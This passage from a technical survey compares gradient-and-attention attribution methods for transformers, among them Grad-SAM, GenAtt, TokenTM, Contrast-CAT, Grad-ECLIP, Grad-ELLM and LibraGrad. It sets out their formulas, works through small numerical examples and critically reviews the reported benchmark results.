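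Grad-SAM uses the same product without propagating it. Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, presented it in November 2021, some months after the GenAtt preprint, so it is a parallel development more than a forerunner. It scores token $j$ by averaging over $L$ layers, $H$ heads and all $n$ tokens that might read from it:

$$r_j = \frac{1}{LHn} \sum_{\ell, m, i} A_{ij}^{\ell,m}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}^{\ell,m}}\right).$$

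Attention weights are never negative, so rectifying the gradient before multiplying gives the same result as rectifying the product. Like AttCAT, Grad-SAM treats whatever is at position $j$ in any layer as belonging to token $j$.

Barkan and colleagues rectified the gradients, setting negative values to zero, because they found that many attention weights in BERT were close to zero but had negative gradients. The products of these weights and gradients could add up and cancel the few positive entries that mattered. In a test that kept only the top 30 percent of tokens in each IMDB review, BERT's F1 score was 0.743 with the unrectified product and 0.949 with Grad-SAM, close to the 0.957 it reached on the full text. But the rectified gradient alone scored 0.946.

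Adding attention to the gradient helped more in a test that masked each method's top 20 percent of tokens in film-review sentences. Accuracy fell by 0.195 with Grad-SAM, 0.179 with the rectified gradient alone and 0.113 with attention alone. But on AG News, a baseline that ranked tokens by attention from [CLS] did better than Grad-SAM, with a drop of 0.177 compared with 0.140.

### The algorithm

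For a model with only self-attention, GenAtt needs one forward pass, one backward pass and four steps.

1. Start with a relevance matrix $R = I$, because each token contains only itself before the first attention layer.
2. In each layer, multiply every head's attention map by its gradient, set negative entries to zero and average over heads:

$$\bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of } (\nabla A \odot A)^+.$$

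3. Update the relevance matrix, working from the first layer to the last:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R.$$

4. Read off the row of $R$ that belongs to [CLS], and ignore the entry for [CLS] itself.

The term $\bar{A}R$ accounts for the mixing of tokens in earlier layers, and the $R$ added to it stands for the skip connection.

Chefer and colleagues describe the update $R + \bar{A}R$ as accumulating relevance. It equals $(I + \bar{A})R$, so the final matrix is the product of $(I + \bar{A})$ over all layers. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (Cui and Fan, 2026) points out that GenAtt (also called GAE) is therefore rollout with gradient-weighted attention maps. Unlike ordinary rollout, GenAtt depends on the class, gives more weight to heads that affect that class, and doesn't rescale the rows to sum to 1.

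GenAtt avoids AttCAT's problem of giving every word a score of zero in the last layer. GenAtt's gradients in that layer are zero outside the [CLS] row of the attention matrix, but that row contains the attention weights from [CLS] to the words.

### One layer with two heads

Suppose a model has one layer, two heads and three tokens: [CLS], $a$ and $b$. Only the [CLS] row matters for the prediction.

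| [CLS] row | [CLS] | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Head 1, gradient | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Head 1, product | 0 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Head 2, attention | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Head 2, gradient | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Head 2, product | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| Rectify, then average (GenAtt) | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| Average, with no rectification first | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.015 |

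Adding the identity gives a final [CLS] row of (1.005, 0.10, 0.105), so GenAtt ranks $b$ just above $a$. Through head 2, $b$ raises the class score by 0.21, and through head 1 it lowers the score by 0.18, but GenAtt discards the negative effect before averaging the heads. Averaging first would make the two effects mostly cancel, putting $a$ far ahead.

If the map should measure a token's net effect, $a$ should rank first, but $b$ has a slightly stronger claim if the map should show where support for the class came from. Chefer and colleagues took rectification over from Transformer Attribution and reported no test of GenAtt without it. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) questions that choice. Rectification also means that GenAtt can't give a token a score below zero, whereas AttCAT could mark "like" as evidence against a negative classification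 of "I do not like this movie".

### How much the propagation traces

With two layers, the product expands to

$$(I + \bar{A}^{(2)})(I + \bar{A}^{(1)}) = I + \bar{A}^{(1)} + \bar{A}^{(2)} + \bar{A}^{(2)}\bar{A}^{(1)}.$$

Only the last term tracks a token's content through two attention steps. If the entries of both matrices are around 0.1, each path in that term contributes around 0.01. Chefer and colleagues note that the accumulated entries are typically small because they are multiplied by gradients. When they are small, GenAtt's result is close to the sum of the separate layers' [CLS] rows, and it mostly attributes the content at each position to the token that started there.

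We can check this on a toy model from Cui and Fan. It has three single-head attention layers with skip connections and nothing else, so it is linear in its input once the attention weights are fixed. Its output is 0.0955, and the exact contributions of its two ordinary tokens are 0.044 and 0.052. GenAtt gives them scores of 0.048 and 0.051, and single-step terms make up more than 97 percent of each. GenAtt ranks the tokens correctly but understates the difference between their contributions. Real models have larger and more varied gradients, so the share from single-step terms will vary between models.

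The ranking can also depend on the scale of the class score, because single-step terms grow in proportion to the gradient and two-step terms grow with its square. Suppose token $a$ has a single-step score of 0.10, while token $b$ has 0.08 plus 0.01 from a two-step path, so $a$ ranks higher. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change the predicted class, but the scores become 1.0 for $a$ and 1.8 for $b$, so $b$ now ranks higher.

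### Text with images, and encoder-decoder models

GenAtt's main novelty was its treatment of models that process two kinds of input. In co-attention, one set of tokens supplies the queries and another supplies the keys and values, so a word can attend to an image region. For a model that takes text and images, GenAtt keeps four relevance matrices. $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ relate text to text and image to image, and both start as the identity. $R^{ti}$ records the relevance of each image token to each text token, $R^{it}$ records the reverse, and both start at zero.

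When text tokens attend to one another, they mix everything they contain, including what they took from the image earlier. GenAtt therefore updates two matrices:

$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar{A}R^{ti}.$$

When text tokens read from image tokens, the updates are

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^\top \bar{A}\, \bar{R}^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{it}.$$

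The second is needed because an image token may already contain text information from an earlier co-attention layer. The same rules apply with text and image swapped.

The bars on $\bar{R}^{tt}$ and $\bar{R}^{ii}$ mark a normalization that compensates for the small gradients. GenAtt subtracts the identity from $R$, divides each row of the remainder by its sum, and adds the identity back. The [CLS] row from the worked example, (1.005, 0.10, 0.105), becomes (1.02, 0.48, 0.50). This raises the share of the row's total that comes from attention context from 17 percent to half. Chefer and colleagues wanted a token's own content and its context to count equally. Huang and colleagues object more generally to adding the skip connection and attention without weighing their importance, so they estimate each one's share from gradients.

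Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures*, make the more basic complaint that Chefer and colleagues define the update for $R^{ti}$ without justifying it. Chefer and colleagues do give the reason that tokens on both sides have already absorbed context. This explains the factor $\bar{R}^{ii}$, since a word that attends to an image region also takes in whatever that region had absorbed. The transposed factor is harder to defend. It credits a text token with what other text tokens take from the image, if those other tokens had earlier drawn on the first. [CLS] can therefore get credit for image content that hasn't reached it yet. Cui and colleagues replace the update with $R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar{A}R^{ii}$, which drops the transposed factor and counts only what each text token itself takes from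 the image.

VisualBERT joins text and image tokens into one sequence, so it needs only the scheme's original self-attention rule. LXMERT processes text and image separately and connects them through co-attention, so it needs every rule. Its [CLS] token belongs to the text, so the scores for image regions come from the [CLS] row of $R^{ti}$.

DETR detects objects in images. Its encoder processes the image, and its decoder starts from a set of queries, each of which can become one detected object. The decoder attends to the encoder's output, but the encoder never attends to the decoder, so GenAtt needs no matrix for the decoder's influence on the encoder. GenAtt applies the ordinary rule in the encoder, both self-attention updates in the decoder, and the first co-attention update where the decoder attends to the encoder's output. Row $j$ of the decoder-to-encoder matrix is the map for detection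 $j$.

### Deletion tests on visual question answering

Chefer and colleagues first tested GenAtt on models that answer questions about images. Using 10,000 random examples from the validation set of a visual question answering dataset, they removed either image or text tokens in order of their scores and measured the area under the accuracy curve. This area should be high when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first and low when the highest-scoring tokens are removed first. Accuracy never reaches zero because the model can often guess the answer from the text when image tokens are removed, or from the image when text tokens are removed.

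| Model and tokens removed | Order | GenAtt | Transformer Attribution | Raw attention | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, image | lowest first | 63.24 | 61.46 | 61.34 | 58.64 |
| LXMERT, image | highest first | 51.10 | 52.75 | 54.17 | 57.23 |
| LXMERT, text | lowest first | 48.70 | 48.24 | 38.32 | 32.05 |
| LXMERT, text | highest first | 21.61 | 21.68 | 32.56 | 39.29 |
| VisualBERT, image | lowest first | 68.40 | 68.19 | 67.68 | 67.44 |
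| VisualBERT, image | highest first | 49.90 | 49.39 | 50.85 | 58.41 |
| VisualBERT, text | lowest first | 52.79 | 49.68 | 46.99 | 40.93 |
| VisualBERT, text | highest first | 31.66 | 33.91 | 36.52 | 40.77 |

GenAtt did best in seven of the eight tests, and Transformer Attribution did best in the other. The remaining baselines were raw attention, rollout, Grad-CAM and a partial form of relevance propagation. GenAtt's advantage over attention alone is large for text. When the highest-scoring words are removed first in LXMERT, its area is 11 points lower than raw attention's and almost 18 lower than rollout's. The gaps are smaller for images. When the lowest-scoring regions are removed first in VisualBERT, GenAtt differs from both by less than a point.

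Only the LXMERT image test depends on the new co-attention rules. Transformer Attribution had no rule for co-attention, so Chefer and colleagues adapted it by using only the last co-attention map. GenAtt's lead of 1.6 to 1.8 points on this test is therefore over an improvised version of its predecessor.

In their appendix, Chefer and colleagues test the method with parts removed. Without the normalization, the LXMERT image result fell from 63.24 to 62.49 when the lowest-scoring regions were removed first, but improved from 51.10 to 50.60 when the highest-scoring ones were removed first, so it isn't clear that the normalization helps on LXMERT. Chefer and colleagues attribute the small differences to LXMERT's image input, which consists of only 36 regions that an object detector has already selected. Accumulation over layers mattered much more. When each update replaced the old matrix instead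 of adding to it, the two image results were 60.41 and 60.40, so removing the regions marked as important hurt performance no more than removing those marked as unimportant.

### Object masks from DETR

The largest reported gains were with DETR. Chefer and colleagues ran it on the 5,000 validation images of MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects, and kept the detections to which it gave a probability above 50 percent. They turned each detection's attribution map into a mask with Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates the map's values into two groups, and compared the mask with the object's outline. DETR had been trained only to draw boxes, not to produce masks.

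GenAtt's average precision was 13.1, followed by Transformer Attribution with 7.2, raw attention with 5.6, partial relevance propagation with 4.7, Grad-CAM with 2.3 and rollout with 0.1. For large objects, GenAtt scored 24.6 and Transformer Attribution 12.4. Chefer and colleagues made the usual test easier by lowering the overlap required for a correct mask from 0.5 to 0.2 and leaving out small objects. They write that with a stricter requirement, the baselines did little better than chance and GenAtt scored two to three times as high as the baselines.

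Much of this lead seems to come from using all the decoder's layers. As with LXMERT, the adapted Transformer Attribution used only the last map of the decoder's attention to the image. Chefer and colleagues also tested a simplified GenAtt that only added up the gradient-weighted maps across the decoder's layers, without the two self-attention factors. It scored 11.5, more than four points above the adapted baseline. Removing only the normalization gave 11.7. The factors and the normalization therefore add about a point and a half.

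Even that 1.5-point difference depends on the threshold used to turn the maps into masks. Cui and colleagues repeated the experiment with Otsu's threshold and again got 13.1 for GenAtt, compared with 11.6 for their own simplified version. At 0.3 times Otsu's threshold, GenAtt scored 7.1 and their version scored 8.9. Adding GenAtt's normalization to their version raised its score from 11.6 to 13.2 at the higher threshold but lowered it from 8.9 to 7.3 at the lower one.

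They argue that the normalization adds noise and that Otsu's method favors noisy maps. In their pictures, GenAtt's map for one cat also faintly highlights a second cat, and its map for an oven includes the pizza. They were promoting a competing method, and they chose 0.3 because the resulting masks looked most like the original heat maps, a subjective criterion. But the reversal shows that the DETR experiment can't settle whether the normalization is an improvement. They didn't rerun Transformer Attribution or raw attention, so we don't know how much of GenAtt's lead over those methods would remain at the lower threshold.

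### Image classification and the case against relevance propagation

Chefer and colleagues also tested GenAtt on ViT-Base, a vision transformer that uses only self-attention. They deleted pixels from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and measured the area under the accuracy curve. The results below are for maps that explain the predicted class.

| Method | Lowest first (higher is better) | Highest first (lower is better) |
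|---|---|---|
| GenAtt | 54.61 | 17.32 |
| Transformer Attribution | 54.16 | 17.03 |
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 |
| Partial relevance propagation | 50.49 | 19.64 |
| Raw attention | 45.55 | 23.99 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 34.06 |

GenAtt and Transformer Attribution each lead on one test by less than half a point. Rollout ignores the class entirely, yet it trails GenAtt by only 1.5 points when the least important pixels are removed first. The gap grows to 2.7 points when the most important pixels are removed first. A map that marks the main object preserves the prediction fairly well in the first case, but finding the pixels that the prediction depends on most seems to require more than attention. Karim and Wildes write in their survey that GenAtt is also superior to other methods on self-attention, but this overstates a near tie. In later tests on newer vision models, GenAtt's results are less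 uniform.

Explaining the true class instead of the predicted one improved GenAtt's results slightly, to 55.67 and 16.72. Chefer and colleagues take this as a sign that the maps are class-specific. The two classes differ only for images that ViT gets wrong, so one would expect a small change from a class-specific method.

On pure self-attention models, GenAtt and Transformer Attribution differ only in whether the gradient multiplies raw attention or propagated relevance. Chefer and colleagues concluded from the near tie on ViT, and from GenAtt's results on VisualBERT, that relevance propagation is unnecessary. They tested this on LXMERT by putting relevance back into GenAtt. The image results went from 63.24 to 62.41 when the lowest-scoring regions were removed first and stayed at 51.10 when the highest-scoring ones were removed first. Neither text result changed by more than half a point.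 They recommended dropping relevance propagation, partly because it requires a special version of every layer in the network, whereas GenAtt needs only the attention maps and their gradients.

The recommendation is reasonable for the form of relevance propagation the experiments tested, but they don't show that every form is redundant. Other researchers kept improving relevance propagation. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) describes GenAtt as state of the art and uses it as a benchmark for new propagation rules designed for attention heads and layer normalization.

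GenAtt has spread well beyond the models it was tested on, partly because it is simple. Cui and Fan list applications to ultrasound images of biopsy sites, audio deepfakes, and the detection of copied or missing stretches of DNA. They also describe later methods that likewise weight the attention maps and then multiply them across layers.

The original experiments give much stronger evidence for preferring GenAtt to attention alone than for preferring it to gradients alone. Apart from Transformer Attribution, the only baseline that used gradients was Grad-CAM, which Chefer and colleagues applied to the heads of the last attention map, not to token features. They didn't test input-times-gradient, Integrated Gradients, or a version of GenAtt that kept the gradients but left out the attention weights. Barkan and colleagues did test Grad-SAM without the attention weights, and on IMDB including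 the weights raised the F1 score by only 0.003.

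## The case that attention and gradients need a further ingredient

AttCAT and GenAtt use different gradients, but both explain predictions using only the product of attention and gradient. Later researchers kept this product and added a measure of how each layer changes a token, a reference text to subtract, or a softer version of the attention weights. Most of the evidence for these additions comes from the papers that proposed them.

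### How a token changes on the way

An attention head transforms each token before passing on a share of it, and the attention weight measures only that share. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Token Transformation Matters* that an attribution map should also account for the transformation. Their method, TokenTM, is for vision transformers.

A head transforms $E_j$, the vector of token $j$ as it enters a layer, into $\tilde{E}_j = E_j W_V W_H$ before sending it to the other tokens. Here $W_H$ is the head's part of the matrix that merges the heads. Even a large attention weight contributes little if the vector it scales, $\tilde{E}_j$, is tiny.

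TokenTM gives each token a transformation weight with two factors:

$$w_j = \frac{\lVert \tilde{E}_j \rVert}{\lVert E_j \rVert} \cdot \frac{\exp(\cos(E_j, \tilde{E}_j))}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(E_k, \tilde{E}_k))}.$$

The first factor is the ratio of the token's new length to its old one. The second depends on the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if the direction stays the same and −1 if it reverses. Wu and colleagues reason that a transformed token keeps a stronger link to the original if its direction changes little. The exponential keeps the second factor positive, and the division makes its values sum to 1 over the tokens.

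Suppose there are only two tokens, whose vectors both have length 10. Token $a$ has an attention weight of 0.6, but the head shrinks its vector to length 2 and rotates it by 90 degrees. Token $b$ has a weight of 0.2, and its vector grows to length 12 and has a cosine of 0.5 with its original direction. Multiplying by the length ratios alone changes the scores from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.12 and 0.24. Multiplying these by the direction factors, 0.38 and 0.62, gives 0.045 and 0.149, so $b$ ranks well ahead of $a$.

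These weights enter an update matrix for each step of the network. With $W$ for the diagonal matrix of the $w_j$, the updates are

$$U_{\text{attention}} = I + \text{mean over heads of } \big((\nabla A)^+ \odot AW\big), \qquad U_{\text{feed-forward}} = I + W.$$

The attention update is GenAtt's with $W$ added. The feed-forward update is new, since GenAtt skips that step. Wu and colleagues treat the feed-forward step as attention in which every token attends only to itself. This update contains no gradient, so it is the same for every class.

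TokenTM starts from a diagonal matrix of the input token vectors' lengths instead of the identity matrix that GenAtt uses. The first attention step divides by those same lengths, so they cancel and leave the lengths of the transformed token vectors. The rest of the procedure follows GenAtt.

Wu and colleagues compared TokenTM with eight other methods. The segmentation and accuracy tests below use DeiT, a vision transformer. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. All the maps in the deletion tests explain the predicted class.

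| Test | Better | TokenTM | GenAtt | Transformer Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet segmentation, mIoU | higher | 64.22 | 61.56 | 61.02 |
| ImageNet deletion, lowest first | higher | 58.12 | 57.53 | 57.48 |
| ImageNet deletion, highest first | lower | 15.75 | 15.88 | 19.00 |
| CIFAR-100 deletion, lowest first | higher | 54.78 | 52.14 | 44.65 |
| CIFAR-100 deletion, highest first | lower | 16.07 | 17.52 | 24.99 |
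| CIFAR-10 deletion, lowest first | higher | 74.90 | 71.67 | 67.65 |
| CIFAR-10 deletion, highest first | lower | 37.14 | 37.77 | 43.64 |
| AOPC, ViT-Base | higher | 0.764 | 0.714 | 0.721 |
| AOPC, ViT-Large | higher | 0.726 | 0.699 | 0.716 |

TokenTM scores best in every test, but its margin varies widely. On ImageNet, it gains 2.7 points of mIoU in segmentation but only 0.13 points when the most important pixels are deleted first. Wu and colleagues present the tighter focus on objects as a sign of faithfulness, but a map can overlap the object better without identifying more of what the model used. The ImageNet deletion results suggest that this accounts for some of the segmentation gain. Wu and colleagues ran these tests themselves and reported no error bars.

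The argument for TokenTM is also weaker against GenAtt than against attention alone. Wu and colleagues list GenAtt among the methods that leave out the transformation, but its gradient already contains the transformed token. As shown earlier, $\partial y/\partial A_{ij}$ is the dot product of the value vector with the direction that raises the class score. If a head doubles the length of that vector, GenAtt's entry doubles. TokenTM then multiplies by the length again, so its entry quadruples. The second multiplication may improve the ranking in practice, but it doesn't correct an omission in GenAtt.

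The direction factor is harder to justify. A head might turn the word "not" into a strong signal for negative sentiment whose vector points in an entirely new direction. The factor would then lower the token's attribution because of the change that matters to the prediction. The gradient directly measures what matters for the class, which is whether the new vector points in the direction that raises the class score.

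In a vision transformer with 197 tokens (196 patches and a [CLS] token), making the factor sum to 1 also means that its average is about 0.005. Unless the length ratios are very large, each attention term becomes far smaller relative to the identity matrix. Paths through two or more attention steps then contribute almost nothing, so TokenTM comes close to adding up the [CLS] rows of the separate layers. In Wu and colleagues' ablation on ViT-Base, the two transformation factors together add about two points of mIoU.

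### Subtracting a reference

Contrast-CAT builds on AttCAT. Han and colleagues argue that a token's vector contains features unrelated to the class being explained, and that multiplying by the gradient doesn't fully remove them. They subtract the corresponding vector from a reference text before applying the gradient and the attention weight:

$$\text{Contrast-CAT}_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \hat{\alpha}_i^{\ell} \; \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i^{\ell}} \cdot (h_i^{\ell} - r_i^{\ell}).$$

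Here $r_i^\ell$ is the reference's vector at position $i$ in layer $\ell$, and $\hat{\alpha}_i^\ell$ is the token's average attention. Setting $r_i^\ell$ to zero gives AttCAT, so AttCAT in effect compares each token with a vector of zeros, which a working BERT would hardly ever produce. Contrast-CAT compares each token with vectors from a real text. But the gradient still comes only from the input being explained, so, unlike Integrated Gradients, the subtraction doesn't solve saturation.

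The references are training texts that the model scores below 0.001 for the class in question. For "It is very slow", which BERT classified as negative, one reference was "It is a whole lot of fun". The formula pairs words by position, so it compares "slow" with "whole". Such pairings are arbitrary, but using many references should even out their effects.

Han and colleagues store 30 references per class and compute a map with each. They run a deletion test on every map, removing its top tokens one by one and recording how far the class probability falls. They keep only the maps that score at least one standard deviation above the mean, and average them to produce the final explanation.

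The results on BERT look like a large advance. The table compares them with those of AttCAT and TIS, which masks sets of tokens, using AOPC with the highest-scoring tokens removed first.

| Dataset | AttCAT | TIS | Contrast-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.527 | 0.560 | 0.703 |
| Yelp | 0.470 | 0.494 | 0.687 |
| SST2 | 0.461 | 0.463 | 0.654 |
| IMDB | 0.644 | 0.618 | 0.738 |
| AG News | 0.289 | 0.354 | 0.434 |

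Contrast-CAT also did best on BERT when the lowest-scoring tokens were removed first. When the highest-scoring tokens were removed first, it did best on all five datasets with DistilBERT, RoBERTa and the left-to-right models GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B. On IMDB with Llama-2, its AOPC was 0.620, compared with 0.368 for AttCAT.

Most of Contrast-CAT's gain over AttCAT on BERT comes from its deletion-test filter. Averaged over the four sentiment datasets, Contrast-CAT's AOPC is 0.696 with the filter and 0.556 without it, while AttCAT's is 0.526. Subtracting references therefore accounts for about 0.03 of the improvement and the filter for 0.14. Without attention weights or the filter, Contrast-CAT averages 0.506, almost the same as CAT's 0.502.

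The filter selects maps using nearly the same test that is later used to score them. Contrast-CAT does find tokens whose removal lowers the probability, but it gets 30 attempts per text and keeps the best, whereas AttCAT gets one. A fair comparison would give AttCAT 30 slightly varied maps and the same filter, but Han and colleagues report no such test. They did find that a stricter filter gave better scores on every sentiment dataset.

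The filter may also explain the largest gap, which was with GPT-2 on IMDB, where AttCAT's AOPC was 0.043 and Contrast-CAT's was 0.706. AttCAT's ranking there was nearly reversed, since removing its lowest-scoring tokens first produced a drop of 0.679. Discarding maps that rank tokens in the wrong order would correct this kind of failure.

There is better evidence that the choice of reference matters. When Han and colleagues took references from the same class as the input, AOPC fell below 0.16 on all four sentiment datasets. Subtracting another negative review from a negative review removes much of the evidence for the class, so the idea behind the contrast seems sound. Random references averaged 0.519, slightly below AttCAT. All of these results, including those for other models, come from Han and colleagues' own experiments.

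### Softer attention weights

The softmax tends to put most of a head's attention on a few tokens. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that attention maps in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, were so sparse that rollout and GenAtt produced confusing explanations. Its method still combines attention with gradients but makes the attention less sparse.

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each produces one vector, and the cosine between the two is the matching score. An explanation of the image therefore depends on the text. For the same photograph, Grad-ECLIP highlights a person's hands for "holding" and the legs for "standing".

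The image vector comes from [CLS], whose output in the last attention layer is a weighted sum of value vectors, $o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$. Zhao and colleagues approximate the matching score $S$ as a linear function of $o$. The weight of each channel, meaning each number in the vector, is the derivative of the score with respect to it. Patch $i$ then gets the score

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\Big), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}.$$

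The channel weights $w_c$ determine which features contribute to the match, and $\lambda_i$ determines how much the patch's position counts. Grad-ECLIP uses value vectors, so it works in the last layer, where AttCAT gives every patch a score of zero because the patches' output vectors have zero gradient.

If $\lambda_i$ were the true attention weight of a single head, the quantity inside the ReLU would equal GenAtt's product for the [CLS] row. With several heads, Grad-ECLIP also differs from GenAtt by adding up the channels of all heads before setting negative values to zero, so heads with opposite effects can cancel. GenAtt sets negative values to zero in each head first.

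Grad-ECLIP loosens the attention weights by replacing the softmax with a rescaling. It linearly rescales the dot products of the [CLS] query with the keys to run from 0 to 1. Suppose three patches have scaled dot products of 8, 6 and 2. The softmax gives them weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, and the rescaling gives 1, 0.67 and 0. The second patch's weight rises from about a seventh of the first's to two thirds of it.

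The drawback is that $\lambda_i$ is no longer the weight that the model used. The defence is that the softmax may select one patch even when others contain much the same information. A loosened map can then show evidence that the model could have used, although an attribution map is supposed to show the evidence it actually used.

Zhao and colleagues tested Grad-ECLIP on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by deleting and inserting pixels and measuring CLIP's classification accuracy. Grad-ECLIP had the best combined score, ahead of raw attention, rollout, GenAtt and Grad-CAM. CLIPSurgery, which compares local image features with the text, did about as well on insertion but poorly on deletion. On image and caption retrieval with MSCOCO, Grad-ECLIP led on most measures.

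Their most informative baseline is Grad-ECLIP with every $\lambda_i$ set to 1, which leaves only values and gradients. It did slightly worse than the full method but better than the other baselines. So the loosened attention helps a little, and most of the advantage over GenAtt on CLIP remains without any attention weights in the map. Grad-CAM is the only outside baseline they scored that combines token features with gradients, and they compared Integrated Gradients only by eye. As before, the method's developers ran these tests themselves.

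### When the model writes one token at a time

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) adapts Grad-ECLIP to language models that generate text. Chan also co-wrote *Grad-ECLIP*. The new method, Grad-ELLM, uses the same formula with loosened weights but requires several changes.

A text generator predicts one token at a time instead of giving a single output, and it has no [CLS] token. It makes each prediction from the vector at the last position, so Grad-ELLM uses that position's query and explains the logit of the generated token. Earlier generated tokens can also influence the next one, so each generated token needs its own map, and Grad-ELLM combines these maps across steps. It also sums over several layers, whereas Grad-ECLIP uses only the last layer for images and the last eight for text.

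Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. For their main measures, they masked tokens at random, with probabilities based on the attribution scores, and kept the expected amount of retained text equal across methods. Masking the tokens that Grad-ELLM scored as important shifted predictions the most on average for both models. The average shift on Llama was 0.919, compared with 0.887 for DeepLIFT, the best gradient-based baseline, and 0.768 for attention alone. On Mistral, the corresponding averages were 0.520, 0.517 and 0.507.

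Neither of Grad-ELLM's leads is secure. The larger lead depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 and random scores reached 1.888. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550, below attention at 0.567 and DeepLIFT at 0.552. The smaller lead, over DeepLIFT, is only 0.003, and Huang and Chan chose the number of layers for each model and dataset using the same measures they report. When they kept the important tokens and masked the rest, Grad-ELLM trailed attention and input-times-gradient on both models.

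Ordinary deletion and insertion give a clearer comparison. The scores below measure how often the prediction flips, averaged over the three classification datasets. Higher scores are better for deletion, and lower scores are better for insertion.

| Test | Attention alone | Best gradient-based baseline | Grad-ELLM | Grad-ELLM with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, deletion | 0.276 | 0.266 | 0.269 | 0.284 |
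| Llama, insertion | 0.152 | 0.142 | 0.175 | 0.158 |
| Mistral, deletion | 0.302 | 0.261 | 0.271 | 0.270 |
| Mistral, insertion | 0.143 | 0.140 | 0.174 | 0.176 |

Attention alone beat Grad-ELLM in all four rows. The gradient-based baselines did slightly worse on deletion and clearly better on insertion. Loosening the attention made Llama's results worse and hardly affected Mistral's. Huang and Chan explain that a loosened map spreads credit over many tokens, so a little noise can change their order. They don't claim that Grad-ELLM is best on every measure. Grad-ELLM is fast, taking 0.32 seconds per IMDB review on Llama compared with 6.45 for Integrated Gradients, but their experiments give no general reason to prefer it to attention or gradients alone.

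### Attention and concepts

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* extends the combination of attention and gradients from tokens to concepts such as "striped". It builds on TCAV, which trains a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for striped images from those for other images. The classifier gives a direction $v_C$ for the concept, and the derivative of the class score along $v_C$ measures how sensitive the score is to the concept.

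The new version calculates this derivative for each token and multiplies it by the attention that [CLS] pays to the token, averaged over heads:

$$S_i = \bar{A}_{\mathrm{CLS},i}\; \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i} \cdot v_C.$$

This has the same form as a layer's AttCAT score, with the concept's direction in place of the token's own vector. The stated motivation is that concept sensitivity and attention complement each other. In a vision transformer's deeper layers, concept sensitivity spreads almost evenly over the patches while attention concentrates on a few, so attention could pick out the patches whose concept information reaches the prediction.

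The experiments don't test whether it does. They compare the new scores with plain TCAV scores and find that they differ, but there is no known right answer to check either set against, as the paper acknowledges. The heat maps are also inconsistent. For the concept "dotted", the spots on one dalmatian got positive scores, while some of the spots on another got negative scores.

A second method in the same work provides more relevant evidence. It assigns credit with Shapley values, which divide a team's payoff by averaging what each member adds to every possible team. One version defines a team's payoff as the sum of its members' rectified attention-times-gradient entries in the [CLS] row. A member adds its own entry to any team it joins, so its Shapley value equals that entry. This version is therefore Grad-SAM restricted to the [CLS] row.

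That restriction made a substantial difference on BERT. Removing the top tokens from IMDB reviews reduced the class probability by an average of 0.236 with the restricted version and 0.115 with Grad-SAM, which averages over all rows. The reduction was 0.133 with the [CLS] row of attention without gradients, and 0.178 with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the model on many masked inputs. On AG News, SHAP scored highest at 0.163, followed by the restricted version at 0.144, attention alone at 0.087 and Grad-SAM at 0.086. The experiment didn't test gradients alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain over attention comes from the gradient itself and how much from multiplying it by attention.

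## The case that a corrected gradient makes attention weights unnecessary

AttCAT, GenAtt and their successors use attention to compensate for faults in the gradient. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) argue that the gradient itself can be corrected. They say gradient-based maps fail on transformers because a few components unbalance the backward pass, the calculation that carries derivatives from the output back to the input. They correct those components and report that a pure gradient method then matches or beats methods that combine gradients with attention.

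### The completeness condition

A network's output depends on its input and on its biases, the constants that its layers add. Mehri and colleagues require input-times-gradient, taken over both, to add up to the output:

$$f(x) = x \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \sum_b b \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial b}.$$

They name this condition FullGrad-completeness, after FullGrad, an older method that also gives biases a share of the credit.

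A layer that multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a bias meets the condition, as does a rectifier, which is linear on either side of zero. Mehri and colleagues prove that chaining or adding such functions preserves the condition, so skip connections don't violate it. Classical convolutional networks consist entirely of such functions, which Mehri and colleagues believe is why gradient maps worked well on them.

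Completeness doesn't guarantee a good map. The earlier example of saturation, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, can be built from a rectifier and two biases as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. At $(1, 1)$ the rectifier is off, so the outer bias gets all the credit and both inputs get none. The attributions add up to the output, but they don't show that the inputs mattered. The 2025 version of Mehri and colleagues' paper describes completeness as a necessary condition for a faithful explanation.

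### Why products double-count and normalization cancels

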